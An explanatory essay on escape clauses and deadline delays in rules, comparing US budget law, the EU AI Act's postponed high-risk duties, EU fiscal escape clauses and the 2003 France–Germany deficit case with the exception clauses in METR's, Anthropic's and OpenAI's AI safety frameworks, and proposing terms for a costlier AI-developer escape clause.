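This was a larger relaxation than the one in 1987, but Congress did more to reduce the deficit in return, and it passed those measures at the same time as it gave up the deadline. The new rules also covered decisions that Congress controlled, whereas the deficit depends heavily on the economy. In 1986 the Congressional Budget Office had attributed more than three-quarters of the expected fall in the next year's deficit to outside forces such as growth and low interest rates, according to the Los Angeles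 Times' *Balanced Budget Proves Elusive*.

Gramm could fairly claim that the threat worked as he intended, since it produced a compromise. Congress extended the new rules in 1993 and 1997. In December 2002, when the requirement to offset new measures was about to trigger automatic cuts, Congress set the recorded balance to zero.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from August 2027 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The rules for general-purpose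 models, including the presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, kept their original timetable.

#### The late standards

The main official reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act states its duties in general terms, and European standards bodies are supposed to explain how a company can meet them. Once the EU publishes a standard in its *Official Journal*, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the duties the standard covers, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Without standards, each company has to work out what the duties mean and risk a regulator disagreeing. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

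The institutions responsible for the rules were therefore partly at fault for the delay, along with the companies bound by them. This makes the case for more time stronger than it was in Congress in 1987. A company can hardly be blamed for not following a standard that does not exist, although it could still have met many of the duties without one.

#### Who asked for the delay and who objected

The European Commission proposed the delay in 2025. Its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said it was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The article cited media reports that large US and European technology companies had lobbied for easier rules and that Washington had raised concerns.

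AI CERTs' *EU Omnibus Delay Reshapes Regulatory Compliance Timeline* reports that consumer groups warned the delay could weaken safeguards in sensitive areas, though it is limited evidence of the opposition. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the delay from the other direction. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus gave Brussels more time without fixing that problem.

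The Commission proposed that the duties apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the proposal, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, even if the tools were not ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the link to readiness and kept only the final dates. Companies now know when the duties start, but they get the full delay even if the standards are ready early. Any further delay needs new legislation, as it would have under the Commission's proposal.

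#### What the EU got in return

The Omnibus meets the condition about a second vote, but it has no interim steps for the companies that benefit from the delay and no penalty for using the extra time badly. It requires the Commission to publish some guidance by August and September 2027 and to have other support ready "in due time", but sets no consequence if the Commission is late again. The law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers. These are gains, but they don't bring a recruitment system closer to meeting the high-risk duties.

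For some products the postponement could become a permanent exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If a company sells one copy of a recruitment system in November 2027, it can keep selling that system for years without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Moving the date gave companies another 16 months to qualify for the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

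On these terms, the Omnibus mostly postpones the choice. If the standards are still missing in autumn 2027, companies can repeat the argument that Parliament and the Council accepted in 2026.

The EU could have postponed only the duties that depended on the missing standards and still required companies, for example, to start keeping records and write a basic risk assessment in August 2026. It could also have limited the exemption to systems already on sale at the original deadline, so that companies gained nothing by launching a product just before the new deadline. An AI developer that sets itself dated goals, as Anthropic does in its safety roadmap, can similarly state in advance which work must continue if a date slips and who must approve a new date.

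## Writing an escape clause

An escape clause is a provision, written in advance, that suspends a threshold under stated conditions and restores it afterwards. This differs from postponing a deadline, where a legislature changes the rule after trouble has arrived. It is hard to write a clause that makes the exception available in a real emergency without making it available all the time.

People will break a rule that has no exception if a shock is large enough, even though such a rule looks stricter. In 1990, for example, Congress replaced the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings targets instead of accepting the automatic cuts. People who have broken a rule outright also have no agreed way to return to it. But if using an exception carries no consequences, anyone who finds the rule inconvenient will use it, and the rule will change nobody's behaviour.

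### Why an exception should have a price

In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann published a model of a central bank that deals with both problems. A government that wants low inflation appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Average inflation falls, but the banker does too little to support output when a shock hits the economy. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, although using it would harm the government too. After an ordinary shock, dismissal would do the government more harm than the banker's policy does, so the banker can keep that policy. If the shock is extreme enough that the policy would do more harm, the banker avoids dismissal by doing more to support output. The more harm dismissal would do to the government, the larger a shock has to be before the banker changes policy.

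*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) reached a similar result for trade agreements. Governments sign these agreements without knowing how hard their industries will press them for protection in later years. With an escape clause, a government can protect an industry temporarily, accept a penalty and return to the agreement with its reputation intact. The other governments tolerate this because they may want to do the same later.

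In the model, governments use the clause repeatedly if the penalty is too low, and the agreement achieves little, but if the penalty is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade treaty, a government that used the escape clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporting countries or face equivalent retaliation.

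Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because governments bargain less hard over terms they can later depart from by accepting a penalty. This matters for AI safety frameworks because most companies adopt them voluntarily and could refuse any that allowed no exceptions.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that obeying a rule costs a government between 0 and 10 each year, with every value equally likely, and that the government learns the cost before deciding whether to obey. To use the escape clause, it must pay the other parties 6 in compensation. The government obeys whenever obeying costs less than 6, which happens in 60% of years. In the other 40%, it pays the compensation and is excused from the rule.

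Working out what happens at other prices requires two more figures. Leaving the agreement for good would cost the government 8, and each year of obedience is worth 6 to the other parties. The net gain in a year when the government obeys is therefore 6 minus the cost of obeying. At a price of 6, the average cost in those years is 3, so the average gain is also 3. The government obeys in 60% of years, so the average gain over all years is 1.8. The compensation doesn't affect this total, because one party pays it and another receives it.

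| Price of the clause | Government obeys | Government uses the clause | Government leaves | Average net gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 1.8 |
| 9 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 1.6, until the government leaves |

The best price is 6, which is what the government's obedience is worth to everyone else. At a lower price, the government uses the clause in some years when obeying would have cost it less than the others lost. At a price of 9, using the clause costs more than leaving, so the government never uses it and obeys until a shock costs more than 8, when it leaves. With a 20% chance of such a shock each year, this happens in the fifth year on average. Until then, an observer would see full compliance and might conclude that the strict rule was working.

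The penalty for abandoning the rule therefore limits the penalty a drafter can attach to the escape clause. If the penalty for abandoning the rule were only 3, nobody would accept a penalty above 3 for using the clause, and the rule could hold in at most 30% of years. A company that can rewrite its own safety framework is in roughly this position. Its drafters can write a demanding escape clause, but the company will amend the framework instead if that is easier.

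Trade negotiators have had the same problem with alternatives to the escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner point out that a government can also protect an industry by accusing foreign firms of dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices, and so avoid the compensation it would owe under the escape clause. Economists have called these complaints "a poor man's" escape clause. Before deciding what a party must give up to use an escape clause, a drafter should list every other way out, including changing the measurement method and reinterpreting the text.

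Drafters can also reduce the pressure to use an escape clause by making the rule easier to obey. In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training. In the example, preparation that halved every shock would reduce the range to between 0 and 5, so the government would never find it worthwhile to incur the penalty of 6.

A government can also exaggerate a shock, because it knows better than its trading partners how much pressure it faces. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies agreements between governments with private information of this kind. One remedy is a waiting period before a government can use the clause again. A government that uses the clause for a minor problem then risks not having it for a major one, which discourages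 exaggeration without requiring any payment.

### The EU's general escape clause

The EU added a general escape clause to its budget rules in 2011. The clause let governments depart temporarily from the required deficit reductions during a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the EU as a whole, as long as this did not endanger the medium-term sustainability of their finances. The European Commission and the finance ministers first activated the clause in March 2020, within weeks of the pandemic reaching Europe.

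No government had to apply for this relief or give anything up in return. That was reasonable in 2020, because the shock hit every country at once and no government could have caused or faked it. Demanding major concessions would only have punished governments for the pandemic.

Ending the suspension was harder, because the clause had no expiry date. In 2021 the Commission said it would decide mainly by whether output had returned to its pre-crisis level, and it expected to end the suspension after 2022. EU output had recovered by the end of 2021, but the Commission kept the clause active through 2023 after Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices soared. This shock was real, but the suspension had been introduced for a different one. In July 2024, after the rules had returned, the finance ministers opened excessive-deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy.

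The EU's 2024 reform of its fiscal rules fixed part of this. The general escape clause now lasts one year at a time, and the Council has to approve each extension.

### The national clause for defence spending

The same reform created a national escape clause for a country hit by exceptional circumstances outside its control that have a major impact on its public finances. The government has to ask for it, the Commission makes a recommendation and the Council decides. In March 2025 the Commission invited all member states to apply together so that they could spend more on defence.

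From 2025 to 2028, a country using the clause can exceed its agreed spending path by up to 1.5% of GDP a year, but only for defence. A country with a GDP of €500 billion could spend an extra €7.5 billion a year, or €30 billion over the four years. If it borrowed all of this, its debt would rise by about 6% of GDP, ignoring interest and economic growth.

The Council activated the clause for fifteen countries in July 2025 and for Germany that October. France, Italy and Spain had not applied by then. The arrangement is now in its second year.

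This clause is better drafted than the general one was in 2020. It has a maximum size, a single purpose and an end date, and no country can grant it to itself. The trigger is more questionable, because governments decide how much to spend on defence even though they don't control the threat from Russia. The war had also been going on for three years by 2025, which makes it closer to a permanent change in spending needs than to a temporary shock.

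The clause also lets a government delay the budget adjustment. Its higher defence spending has to fit back under the ordinary limits from 2029, and whoever is in office then will have to find the money. Lenders may charge high-debt countries more interest on the extra debt, a cost not set out in the clause, which may help explain why some of them hesitated to use it.

### METR's model wording

METR addressed the problem of exceptions when it first proposed safety frameworks for AI developers. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the organisation considered what would happen if cautious developers stopped and reckless ones carried on. It suggested that developers write in some flexibility, on these conditions:

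- The developer believes that the risks from other developers' continued scaling, meaning their work on more capable models, are unacceptably high.
- It has exhausted the other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation.
- It keeps working with states or other authorities on immediate limits that would apply to every developer, itself included.
- It tells its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe.

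The last condition discourages companies from using the clause, because a company that says this gives regulators a reason to intervene and its own staff a reason to leave. METR also wanted the company to make clear that the danger was immediate and came partly from its own systems, and to be accountable for the decision to go ahead.

The clause does not require the developer to tell the public, though, so a developer could comply through confidential briefings. It also has no end date, so a developer that had invoked it once could continue indefinitely, provided that it kept pressing for limits on everyone.

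### Anthropic's first and second policies

Anthropic's first policy included a much narrower exception. The company could "envisage a substantial loosening" of its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. AI also had to be useful in stopping the actor. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments and would present its case publicly "to the extent possible".

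An ordinary commercial rival would not have met this description. According to a footnote elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic could not justify a dangerous model on the grounds that other companies' models were dangerous too.

In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause and moved it to a footnote. Under the second policy, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The other developer's actions also had to pose a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small.

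The trigger changed from a rogue state being close to causing a catastrophe to any serious competitor having weaker safeguards. The earlier policy had rejected other companies' models as a reason to relax its requirements, but the new clause relied on them. Instead of consulting governments before the decision, Anthropic would now acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in making the case for regulation to the US government.

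Outsiders would find the second trigger difficult to check, because whether a rival is "on track to imminently pass" a threshold depends on models it has not released and tests it may not have published. Karnofsky has acknowledged that even Anthropic finds it very hard to know how capable its competitors' internal models are or how well those models are protected.

As GovAI observed, this footnote made all the policy's commitments conditional in principle, although many readers thought the promise to pause was binding. A drafter who wants readers to understand how firm a commitment is should put any exception next to it. In the second policy, the footnote was attached to the procedure for policy changes, far from the safeguards it could be used to lower.

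The second policy did have a good provision for smaller shocks. If Anthropic needed its ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. For example, the company could block a model's responses in a dangerous field or store its weights on an isolated network. If no such measure worked, the company would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. Such substitutes reduce the need for an escape clause because they let a developer miss a technical requirement without accepting more risk.

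### OpenAI's adjustment provision

OpenAI added its own provision in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

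Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this provision. It lets a careless competitor weaken OpenAI's safeguards, but only by releasing a model, and a release is public, so outsiders can at least see whether it has happened. Anthropic's second clause could apply before a rival released anything.

The fourth condition sets a minimum, but that minimum depends on the developer with the weakest safeguards. Suppose (again with invented figures) that OpenAI requires its safeguards to stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 51% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself would decide whether an increase in risk was "meaningful".

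### How the clauses compare

| Clause | Trigger | Who declares it | Cost of use | Expiry | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general clause, 2020–2023 | Severe downturn in the euro area or the EU | Commission and finance ministers | None | None fixed | Public decision |
| EU national clause for defence | Exceptional circumstances outside the country's control | Council, at the country's request | None at first; the ordinary limits return in 2029 | End of 2028 | Public decision |
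| METR's model wording, 2023 | Unacceptable risk from other developers, with other remedies exhausted | The developer | Admitting that its scaling is no longer safe | None | To employees, board and state authorities |
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | Extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | Justifying the decision | None | To the public, as far as possible |
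| Anthropic's second policy, 2024 | A rival passing or nearing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, creating serious risk | Anthropic | Advocacy for US regulation | None | Acknowledging the overall risk; no audience named |
| OpenAI's provision, 2025 | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Staying more protective than the rival | None | Public acknowledgement |

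None of the four AI clauses has an expiry date, and each lets the developer that wants relief decide whether it qualifies. The EU's national clause is stricter on both points.

The AI clauses also mainly require statements and advocacy from a developer that invokes them. METR's proposed clause is the most demanding because the developer has to admit that its own work is unsafe. By contrast, Anthropic's second clause would let the company describe the risk as an industry-wide problem to which it added little, and OpenAI would announce that overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

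### Would anyone notice?

Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of safety frameworks, but he now doubts that invoking such a clause would do much good. METR assumed in its wording that a developer could show the world it had reached a dangerous level, which a developer in the grey zone cannot do. If a company in that zone announced that its work was no longer safe, the announcement would probably not alarm anyone. Worse, its rivals would learn that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient without anyone reacting.

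He therefore preferred to revise Anthropic's policy openly before the company needed the exception. He considered keeping the new policy in reserve until then, and did not think this would have been obviously wrong. But it would have given staff two incompatible plans, and he thought they needed to know which safety work to put first.

GovAI also objected that relying on the clause gives developers an incentive to understate how much they add to the total risk, since they can use the clause only by arguing that they add little.

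The main reply is that even an unused clause keeps the standard visible. Under Anthropic's old policy, as GovAI explained, the company started from a high level of protection and could lower it only if competitors did not match it. Under the 2026 policy, which lists commitments that depend on competitors in an appendix, it starts lower and adds stronger protections if others adopt them or if it has a clear lead. Critics can ask a developer that lowers its protections why it abandoned its earlier standard, but they have no earlier standard to cite if a developer starts low and stays there. GovAI accepted that the old promise to pause had made releasing a poorly protected model a greater risk to Anthropic's reputation, although on balance it supported the revision.

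Lohmann's later work helps explain this disagreement. It argued that the political harm from overriding an institution depends on the institution's audience. Some breaches damage the institution's credibility, while others "do not register". If Karnofsky is right about the audience, invoking METR's clause would do a developer almost no political harm, and Lohmann's theory implies that developers would use it freely. Anthropic replaced its policy without invoking the clause, so nobody knows how the public, its staff or the US government would have reacted.

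The reply is persuasive if a developer still intends to meet the standard, but weak if it has already decided not to, because the visible standard would then mislead the people relying on it. Karnofsky's objection is a good reason not to make an announcement the only consequence of using an exception. It doesn't justify ruling out exceptions, since a drafter can choose consequences that don't depend on anyone being alarmed.

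### Costs that don't depend on public alarm

An AI developer could give up something it wants in exchange for an exception. For example, it could agree not to start training a larger model while the exception lasts. A company that had invoked the clause to keep up with a rival could then release its current model but could not use the exception to move further ahead. The delay to its next model would grow each month, so the company would have a reason to get its safeguards ready.

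A clause built on this idea might contain the following terms:

1. The exception applies only after a rival has released a model that an independent evaluator places above the same capability threshold, without comparable safeguards.
2. The developer publishes the evaluator's finding, names the safeguard it is lowering and states its own estimate of the added risk.
3. The exception covers that safeguard alone, and the developer states a minimum level that it will maintain whatever the rival does.
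4. The exception lasts 90 days. The developer starts no larger training run in that time.
5. An extension needs a new finding on the rival's current safeguards. After the exception ends, the developer can't use it again for the same threshold for a year.

The 90 days and the year are examples, and a drafter should base the actual periods on how long the missing safeguard would take to build. If the work needs six months, a 90-day exception would have to be extended at least once, which may be useful as a check on progress. An escape clause is the wrong tool for work that needs five years, because the problem isn't temporary.

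The ban on larger training runs also needs a limit. A company that expected the ban to cost it its position in the industry would rather amend the framework than accept it, just as the government in the example leaves when following the clause would be worse for it than leaving. The drafter can apply the same notice period and publication duties to amendments that lower a safeguard. Otherwise the developer will amend the framework instead of using the escape clause, and the clause will have a clean record only because it was never used.

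## Who could block the relaxation of the euro's deficit limit

Whether amending a rule is harder than using its escape clause depends on who has to agree to the amendment. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, George Tsebelis (2000) uses the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree to a change. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the harder it is to change the existing rule.

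In a hypothetical example, the deficit limit is 3% of GDP and every government must consent to a change. Each government accepts any limit that is closer to its own ideal than 3% is. A government whose ideal is 4% accepts anything between 3% and 5%, and one whose ideal is 6% accepts anything between 3% and 9%, so the two could agree on any limit up to 5%. Adding a third government with an ideal of 5% doesn't change that range, because it accepts everything the other two can agree on. But a government with an ideal of 2.5% accepts only limits between 2% and 3%, so the limit can't change if its consent is also required.

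Tsebelis takes no side on whether change is good, since that depends on whether one likes the existing arrangement. A veto protects whatever happens when people fail to agree. Euro governments had vetoes over both amending the deficit limit and punishing countries that exceeded it. Vetoing an amendment would keep the limit in place, while vetoing punishment would protect a country that had broken it.

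### The excessive-deficit procedure in 2003

The 3% limit continued to apply after a country joined the euro. In 1997 governments added the Stability and Growth Pact, which set deadlines for enforcing it. The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004) describes the procedure as it then stood:

1. The European Commission monitored national budgets. If it considered a deficit excessive, it sent an opinion to the Council, which here means the member states' finance ministers.
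2. The ministers decided by qualified majority, a system of weighted votes, whether the deficit was excessive. The country concerned could vote at this step.
3. If the deficit was excessive, the ministers recommended a correction. The country had up to four months to act and normally had to correct the deficit by the following year.
4. If the country took no effective action, the ministers could find that it had failed and publish their recommendations.
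5. Within another month, they could give the country formal notice to make the cuts they judged necessary. Only euro countries voted on this.
6. If the country did not comply, the ministers were supposed to impose sanctions within two months of the notice. These could include an interest-free deposit or a fine.

From the third step on, each decision needed a recommendation from the Commission and two thirds of the weighted votes, not counting those of the country concerned. Governments with just over a third of the votes could therefore stop the procedure at any of these steps. The Commission could not bypass them by suing the country, because the treaty ruled out such lawsuits over excessive deficits. In a 1997 resolution, heads of government had invited, but did not require, the ministers "always" to impose sanctions on a euro country that failed to act.

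### The Council meeting of 25 November 2003

The Commission began proceedings against Germany in November 2002 and against France in April 2003, and ministers declared both deficits excessive within a few months. Romano Prodi, the Commission's president, had called the Pact "stupid" in October 2002, and President Jacques Chirac of France asked for "a more political interpretation" of its rules in July 2003.

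France had until 3 October 2003 to take action and until 2004 to correct its deficit. On 8 October the Commission concluded that France had not taken effective action. It then recommended a formal notice that would extend the deadline to 2005 but require France to cut its cyclically adjusted deficit, which leaves out the effects of booms and recessions, by 1% of GDP in 2004. In early November the euro countries' ministers postponed the decision, partly because the French finance minister had promised to reduce the structural deficit. Only the Netherlands, Austria and Finland objected, according to Agence Europe's *Postponement until 25 November of decision on French excessive deficit* (2003). On 18 November the Commission recommended a similar notice for Germany, with a cut of 0.8% of GDP in 2004 and the same 2005 deadline.

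So the Commission was itself willing to relax the deadline. The European Central Bank wrote in its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* (2003) that the Commission's recommendations had already gone "to the limit" of the room for interpreting the rules.

The ministers rejected the recommendations on 25 November. A US diplomatic cable republished by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, lists eight countries that voted to find that France and Germany had taken no effective action: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Greece, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The six that used the euro also voted for the notices. The ministers adopted a compromise text instead. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain were the only euro countries to oppose it.

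The table applies the voting weights then in the treaty to these accounts. France and Germany each had ten votes, so the totals are the same in both cases.

| Decision | Votes that counted | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find that the country took no effective action | 77 | 52 | 37 | Failed |
| Give the country formal notice | 60 | 40 | 30 | Failed |
| Adopt the compromise | 60 | 40 | 40 | Passed |

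Neither France nor Germany could vote on its own notice, but each could vote on the other's. Germany's support would have given the notice to France exactly the 40 votes it needed, and France's support would have done the same for the notice to Germany. Even with the other country's vote, the earlier finding would have failed, with 47 votes. Belgium and Greece supported both the notices and the compromise, and the compromise would have failed if either had withheld its vote.

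In the compromise, the ministers welcomed each country's public promise to bring its deficit below 3% by 2005 and agreed to hold the procedure "in abeyance". They would reconsider the notice if a country broke its promise. Pedro Solbes, the commissioner for economic affairs, objected that only a system based on rules could ensure equal treatment. Giulio Tremonti, the Italian finance minister, defended the decision as consistent with the Pact.

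The Council later argued in court that weaker growth than forecast had made it impossible for France and Germany to correct their deficits in time. The Commission did not dispute the economic case for an extension, and both institutions wanted the same new deadline. They disagreed about what would happen if a country missed it. Under the Commission's plan, the two countries would have been one step from sanctions. Under the compromise, they had only made promises, and the ministers would have to vote again before acting. The Independent's *France and Germany escape fines for breaking euro rules* judged that the compromise effectively ended any prospect of sanctions, which could have reached 0.5% of GDP.

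### What the Court annulled and what it left to the Council

The Commission sued the Council, and the European Court of Justice ruled on 13 July 2004. The Court refused to review the failed votes because, without the required majority, the Council had made no decision that the Court could annul.

The Court annulled the main parts of the compromise for two reasons. First, governments had agreed in 1997 that they could suspend the procedure only if a country was complying with the Council's recommendation or notice, but the ministers had tied the suspension to promises that France and Germany had made on their own. Second, by moving the deadline to 2005, the ministers had changed their earlier recommendations, which they could do only if the Commission proposed it. Only euro countries had voted on these changes, although all EU countries were entitled to vote.

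The Commission therefore had a veto over changes to a recommendation, and the Court enforced it. A minority of governments could also block the next step against France and Germany. The Court allowed this, accepting that the procedure could stall simply because the ministers failed to reach a majority. It also confirmed that ministers with enough votes could change what the Commission recommended if they assessed the economy, the measures or the timetable differently from the Commission.

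Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels research institute, told VOA that the Council still had "the last word" on fines but could no longer use whatever procedure it wanted. *Court Annuls EU Ministers’ Deficit Decision* (Barthelemy, 2004) reported that Prodi said the ruling confirmed the Pact's role, while Germany welcomed the flexibility it believed the ruling allowed. France and Germany were then expected to exceed the 3% limit for a third year running, according to The Irish Times' *EU court annuls decision to suspend budget pact*.

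The Court mentioned one remedy the Commission had not used, suing the Council for failing to act. It did not decide whether such a lawsuit could ever require the ministers to give a country notice.

### How governments rewrote the procedure

#### The 2005 reform

In March 2005, under pressure from France and Germany, governments kept the Pact's 3% deficit limit and 60% debt limit but accepted more reasons for exceeding the deficit limit. Before the reform, a recession normally excused a deficit above 3% only if the economy had shrunk by at least 2% in a year. Afterwards, any fall in output could be enough, as could a long period of very slow growth. Ministers could also consider a country's debt, its cyclically adjusted budget and whether the deficit came from measures to raise productivity.

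Other parts of the reform were stricter. Each country got its own medium-term target for the structural deficit, and euro countries that had not reached theirs had to reduce that deficit by at least 0.5% of GDP a year. A government carrying out a costly pension reform could depart from this path temporarily, but only if its ordinary deficit stayed within 3% of GDP.

#### The 2011 reform

During the euro area's debt crisis, governments changed the voting rule for fines on euro countries. Previously, a country could avoid a fine if it had allies with just over a third of the votes. Under the new rule, a fine recommended by the Commission stood unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it.

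If the 2003 notices to France and Germany had stood unless two thirds of the votes were against them, each country would have needed 40 votes to block its notice. Only 30 votes were missing from the Commission's side, so both notices would have taken effect as the votes were cast. But the coalition behind the compromise had 40 votes, so it could still have blocked the notices if all its members had been willing to reject them outright.

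In 2012, 22 countries also signed the Fiscal Compact, a separate treaty that required them to adopt national mechanisms for correcting their budgets automatically. *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules* (Larch, Jankovics and Busse) found that countries complied better where these mechanisms were better designed and where government was more efficient.

#### The cancelled fines of 2016

The new voting rule gave the Commission more power, because a fine could take effect automatically only if the Commission recommended it. In July 2016 ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had failed to take effective action on their deficits. Under the 2011 rules, each could be fined up to 0.2% of GDP. Both governments asked for leniency, and the Commission recommended a fine of zero. The ministers did not overturn that recommendation in August.

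The 2011 reform had made it harder for ministers to overturn the Commission's recommendation, whether severe or lenient. Ministers who wanted to fine Spain would have needed a qualified majority to change the Commission's proposed fine of zero. The reform removed the blocking minority that had protected France and Germany, but a country could now escape a fine by persuading the Commission. A drafter who wants an automatic penalty has to fix the amount in the rule and say who, if anyone, may reduce it.

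#### The 2024 reform

The 2024 rules focus on government spending, which ministers control more directly than the deficit. Each country writes a medium-term plan, and the Council limits how fast the country's net spending may grow. The plan normally covers a four-year adjustment period, but a country that commits to reforms and investment can have a longer one.

The *Compliance Tracker* of the European Fiscal Board, an independent body that advises the Commission, lists the main numerical tests before and after the change. Until 2024, a country short of its structural target passed if it improved its structural balance by 0.5% of GDP a year. From 2025, the required improvement is 0.4% a year for a country on the ordinary timetable and 0.25% for a country with an extension. An improvement of 2% of GDP would have taken four years under the old test, and would take five under the new one, or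 eight with an extension. The comparison is approximate because the new test leaves out interest payments.

### Why the 3% and 60% limits survived

Governments rewrote the procedure three times in twenty years without changing either number. Both numbers are in a protocol to the treaty. Under the article that governs the procedure, the Council can replace the protocol only if the Commission proposes it and every government agrees. The European Parliament and the European Central Bank must be consulted but have no veto.

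The unanimity requirement can't be the whole explanation. The 1997 regulation that set the procedure's deadlines had also required unanimity, as the European Court of Justice noted, and governments still amended it.

| Decision | Who has to agree | If they do not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Change 3% or 60% in the protocol | The Commission and every government | The numbers stay |
| Change the 1997 regulation | The Commission and every government | The procedure stays |
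| Change a recommendation to a country (2003) | The Commission and two thirds of the other governments' votes | The recommendation stays |
| Give a country formal notice (2003) | The Commission and two thirds of the other euro countries' votes | The country receives no notice |
| Fine a euro country (after 2011) | The Commission, unless a qualified majority of ministers objects | The country pays nothing if the Commission recommends no fine |

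Tsebelis's point about the distance between veto holders helps explain the difference. In a vote on the number itself, no new figure would suit both the governments that want a higher limit and those that want to keep or lower it. The procedure has many parts, so governments can trade one for another. In 2005, for example, governments that wanted more discipline got yearly targets in return for allowing more accepted reasons for exceeding the limit.

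Governments that found the limit too strict also had less reason to seek a higher number once the procedure became more lenient. With enough accepted excuses and little risk of fines, a country could run a deficit of 4% under a 3% limit. Anyone would have noticed a change from 3% to 4%, while few voters would notice a new definition of a severe downturn. The veto over the protocol therefore kept the numbers in place but did less to preserve their effect.

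Veto holders can also lose their vetoes, as the blocking minority did for fines in 2011. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that institutional vetoes, such as those of upper houses of parliament, are more likely to be weakened or abolished if they are restrictive, unless the bodies involved consistently have a similar political make-up. If an outside body is given the power to refuse changes to a threshold, that power therefore needs protection as well as the threshold. If the people bound by the threshold can abolish the veto by a simple vote, they may do so the first time it causes them trouble.

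### The rules in 2026

The reference values are still 3% of GDP for the deficit and 60% for debt, but the national plans are now the main standard for judging a country's budget. Larch and colleagues say the Fiscal Compact has in practice ceased to exist since the 2024 reform. The national escape clause also gives many countries extra room for defence spending.

The change of rules weakened supervision for a time. The European Fiscal Board found that the Commission relaxed its surveillance in 2024, while the old rules still applied, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase* (October 2025). The board's chair, Pieter Hasekamp, said the new system "could have got off to a better start".

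By March 2026 the board instead found the Commission's review of the 2026 budgets too "mechanical", according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board warns against “mechanical” application of Stability and Growth Pact*. It objected that the Commission was sorting countries into categories by their compliance and paying too little attention to other economic factors. The two criticisms are compatible, but it is hard to satisfy both, because a supervisor with wide discretion can be too lenient and one that keeps to the numbers may miss something important.

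In *The Implementation of the Revamped European Fiscal Rules*, Gordo credits the reform with addressing the old system's complexity and weak compliance. But she warns that independent fiscal institutions have too small a role, which could undermine the new rules' credibility.

### How often countries complied

The European Fiscal Board's staff check whether each country's figures meet simplified versions of the EU's four main fiscal rules, which cover the deficit, debt, the structural balance and spending. They ignore legal exceptions. A country passes the deficit test if its deficit is no more than 3% of GDP, or if it exceeds 3% by at most half a percentage point for a single year.

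From 1998 to 2021, countries passed these tests in just over half of all cases. The average pass rate was 67% for countries with debt below 60% of GDP and 33% for countries with debt above 90%. Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland passed at least two thirds of the time, while France, Italy, Greece and Portugal passed a third of the time or less. Some of these results are hypothetical, because the staff also applied the tests to years before a country had joined the EU or a rule existed.

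Compliance also depends on the state of the economy. In 2007, just before the financial crisis, more than 80% of countries met the deficit and debt rules, but far fewer met the structural balance rule, which is meant to exclude the effects of a boom. A country could meet the best-known rules while its underlying budget was getting worse.

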